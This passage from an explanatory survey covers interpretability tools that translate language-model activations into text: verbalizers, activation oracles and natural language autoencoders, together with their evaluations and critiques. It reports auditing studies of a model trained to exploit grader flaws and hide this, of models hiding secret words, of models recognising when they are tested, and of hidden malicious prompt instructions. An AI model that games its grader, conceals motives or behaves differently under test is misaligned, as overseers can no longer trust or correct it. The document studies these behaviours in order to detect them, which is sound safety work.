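The model learned most of the skill from a few thousand pairs, and the skill carried over to new features and to a smaller SAE trained on the same layer. On the smaller SAE, agreement was 64.4 per cent under the training filter. When the researchers added two directions at once, labelled "love and enthusiasm" and "coffee and its contexts", the verbalizer wrote "love of coffee".

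The verbalizer is trained on Neuronpedia's labels, which were inferred from activating texts, so it learns to predict what an explainer would have written after reading the top examples. Meng and colleagues nonetheless present the method as a way past superficial explanations inferred from such texts. If the labels regularly leave out weak activations or effects on the output, the verbalizer learns to leave them out too, and doing so raises its agreement score. The filter adds another bias by removing many of the features that are hard to label.

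Random mistakes in the training labels, by contrast, may partly cancel out over thousands of training pairs. Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the verbalizer labels it "forever", the word the feature responds to most strongly in every example. However, the researchers selected that case, and they acknowledge that the verbalizer may inherit errors from its training labels. They do not run the activation tests that could show whether its labels are better than the ones it learned from.

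### Describing a single activation

Each label discussed so far is a claim about one unit on all inputs. Researchers can also give a verbalizer the activation vector from one token in one text. This vector mixes everything the model represents at that point, so the description may mention the topic, the tone and the expected next word at once.

Recall and precision, as used for unit labels, do not apply to a description of this kind, because it makes no prediction about other texts. If it mentions finance, a reader does not learn which unit carries that information or when that unit will next be active. But it can help answer questions that a list of unit labels answers only indirectly, such as why a model gave one strange reply.

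In December 2025, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. They built on work by Pan and colleagues, who had trained models for narrower versions of the task. An oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and the researchers add the activations at the placeholders, much as in SAEVerbalizer. About a million training examples covered three tasks:

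- answering questions about the instructions a model had received, given activations from its conversation;
- answering yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement is true;
- predicting up to 20 tokens that come before or after the activations.

The researchers then applied the oracles to models that other people had fine-tuned to keep secrets. One set of models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability tool. Across four auditing tasks, it matched or beat all earlier tools that use a model's internals, though on one task a method that needs no access to the internals did better.

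However, an oracle always gives an answer. Karvonen and colleagues report that it often guesses wrong without indicating uncertainty, because it wasn't trained to do so. The wording of a question can also suggest a plausible answer. If someone asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may say "yes" more because of the question than because of the activation.

### Natural language autoencoders

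Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, from May 2026, need neither a question nor a known right answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V turns an activation h into a text z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor R reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

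L = E[ ‖h − R(z)‖² ], where z is a text that V writes for h.

The structure is the same as in a sparse autoencoder, with an English text in place of the list of active features. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ],

where h̄ is the average activation. If predicting h̄ every time gives an error of 0.5, and the rebuilt activations have an error of 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

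L does not require the text to be readable. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, training was unstable and the verbalizer produced nonsense. They therefore begin with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads the text up to some token and summarizes what a language model would be using to predict the next one. V learns to write this summary from the activation, and R learns to rebuild the activation from the summary. After the warm start alone, the rebuilt activations explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance.

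The two copies then train together, R by ordinary regression and V by reinforcement learning. V writes several texts for each activation and receives a higher reward for those from which R rebuilds the activation more accurately. A penalty keeps V's writing close to its style after the warm start. The finished autoencoders, for three Claude models, explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

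A high fraction would mean little if V and R had developed a private code. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also edited the texts to test whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, the verbalizer's text mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through R, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house". In another test, the model's instructions rewarded even numbers, and changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the verbalizer's text made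 the model choose odd numbers more often. The researchers warn that this second result is brittle and seems not to recur on the public version of the model.

The most useful evidence about auditing comes from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it, and to hide this. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an automated auditor using the autoencoders, but without access to the model's training data, identified the hidden motive in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent with other tools. Success also depended on the layer. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced texts that mentioned the grading system, while one trained two-thirds of the way through did not. A topic's absence from the texts is therefore weak evidence that the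 model does not represent it.

### Invented details

The texts often contain false statements. In the couplet example, the verbalizer quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. To study such errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model extract checkable claims from the texts and compare them with what the model under study had read. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

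Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, although reconstruction kept improving.

On average, deleting a true claim from a text made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the texts for recurring themes and look for confirmation elsewhere. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the texts mentioned Russian long before the reply began, so the researchers suspected faulty training data and found translated prompts paired with untranslated answers.

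Anyone can check a claim about the prompt by reading the prompt, but false claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to catch, and the measured error rates do not cover them.

### Does a verbalizer only restate the text?

A verbalizer could also produce accurate descriptions without revealing anything new. An activation contains a lot of information about the words around it, and a verbalizer might recover those words and comment on them as any reader would. The training methods encourage this, because activation oracles learn to predict nearby tokens and the autoencoder's warm start uses summaries of the preceding text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizers sometimes quote the prompt word for word, though they cannot reproduce long prompts in full because their texts are limited to under 500 tokens.

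A test can rule out restatement only if the answer is absent from the text. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle a model's activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. Oracles for open models correctly answered questions about details such as the person's favourite food about 14 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. Some of the information in the answers must therefore come from what the model learned in fine-tuning, though the oracles missed most of what it had learned.

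A cleaner test holds the text constant and changes the model. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three versions of each of four open models, each version to hint at a different secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"). They applied Anthropic's released verbalizers, trained on the original models, without any changes. All three versions received identical prompts that contained none of the words. The verbalizer named a version's own secret word at 12 to 25 per cent of positions, and another version's word at 2.8 per cent at most. Because the prompts were identical, restating the text cannot explain these differences.

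This answers the objection for these models, but for verbalizers in general it shows only that they can report something beyond the text, not that they usually do. A word that a model has been fine-tuned to hint at is also likely to be unusually prominent in its activations. In another experiment by Torrielli and colleagues, on prompts with hidden malicious instructions, descriptions mentioned the attack 13 to 66 times as often at positions inside those instructions as outside them. That is useful to an auditor, but a verbalizer that only restated nearby words would also mention the attack more often there.

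### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that rebuilding an activation from a text shows only that the text contains enough information to pick out that activation, not that it correctly describes what the activation does. This objection would stand even if the texts contained no invented details.

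Their example is a text in two parts. The first says the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second says the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the reconstructor, in which case deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second part with a false account, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the new words shifted the rebuilt vector. The reconstruction error cannot distinguish the true account from the false one, but changing the activation and watching the model's output could.

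The results on deleted claims fit this argument. Removing a false claim related to the passage harmed reconstruction more than removing an unrelated one. Šekrst and Geld point out that this difference would be expected if the score measured closeness, but not if it measured truth.

The editing experiments are the best reply because they test the texts by their effect on behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that the experiments show a causal link between the activation and the model's choice, but deny that this link establishes what the activation is. Swapping "rewarded" for "penalised" would have the same effect whether the activation held a belief about rewards, a copy of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers.

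The dispute matters most for tests of whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic reports that the verbalizer's texts showed signs of such recognition on 26 per cent of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. As predicted, the signs became more frequent when researchers steered the model towards this awareness and less frequent when they steered it away. They also tended to decline as prompts became more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that the results would be the same if the activation encoded only how artificial a prompt looked.

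They are right that the reconstruction error cannot settle this, and that independent checks are hardest to find for hidden motives and deception, where auditors most need them. But the limits of what the score proves do not show that the descriptions are usually wrong. The older labels have the same limitation, since a high simulation score is not evidence about a neuron's role either.

### Use in practice

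The computation required also limits these tools. Anthropic's verbalizers write hundreds of tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Torrielli and colleagues found that auditors can skip most positions. On three of their four datasets, describing only the 5 per cent of positions that a simple model picked from the structure of the conversation achieved 95.8 per cent of the success rate achieved by describing every position.

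Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss more. Translating activations into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic uses such tools as the basis for monitors in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
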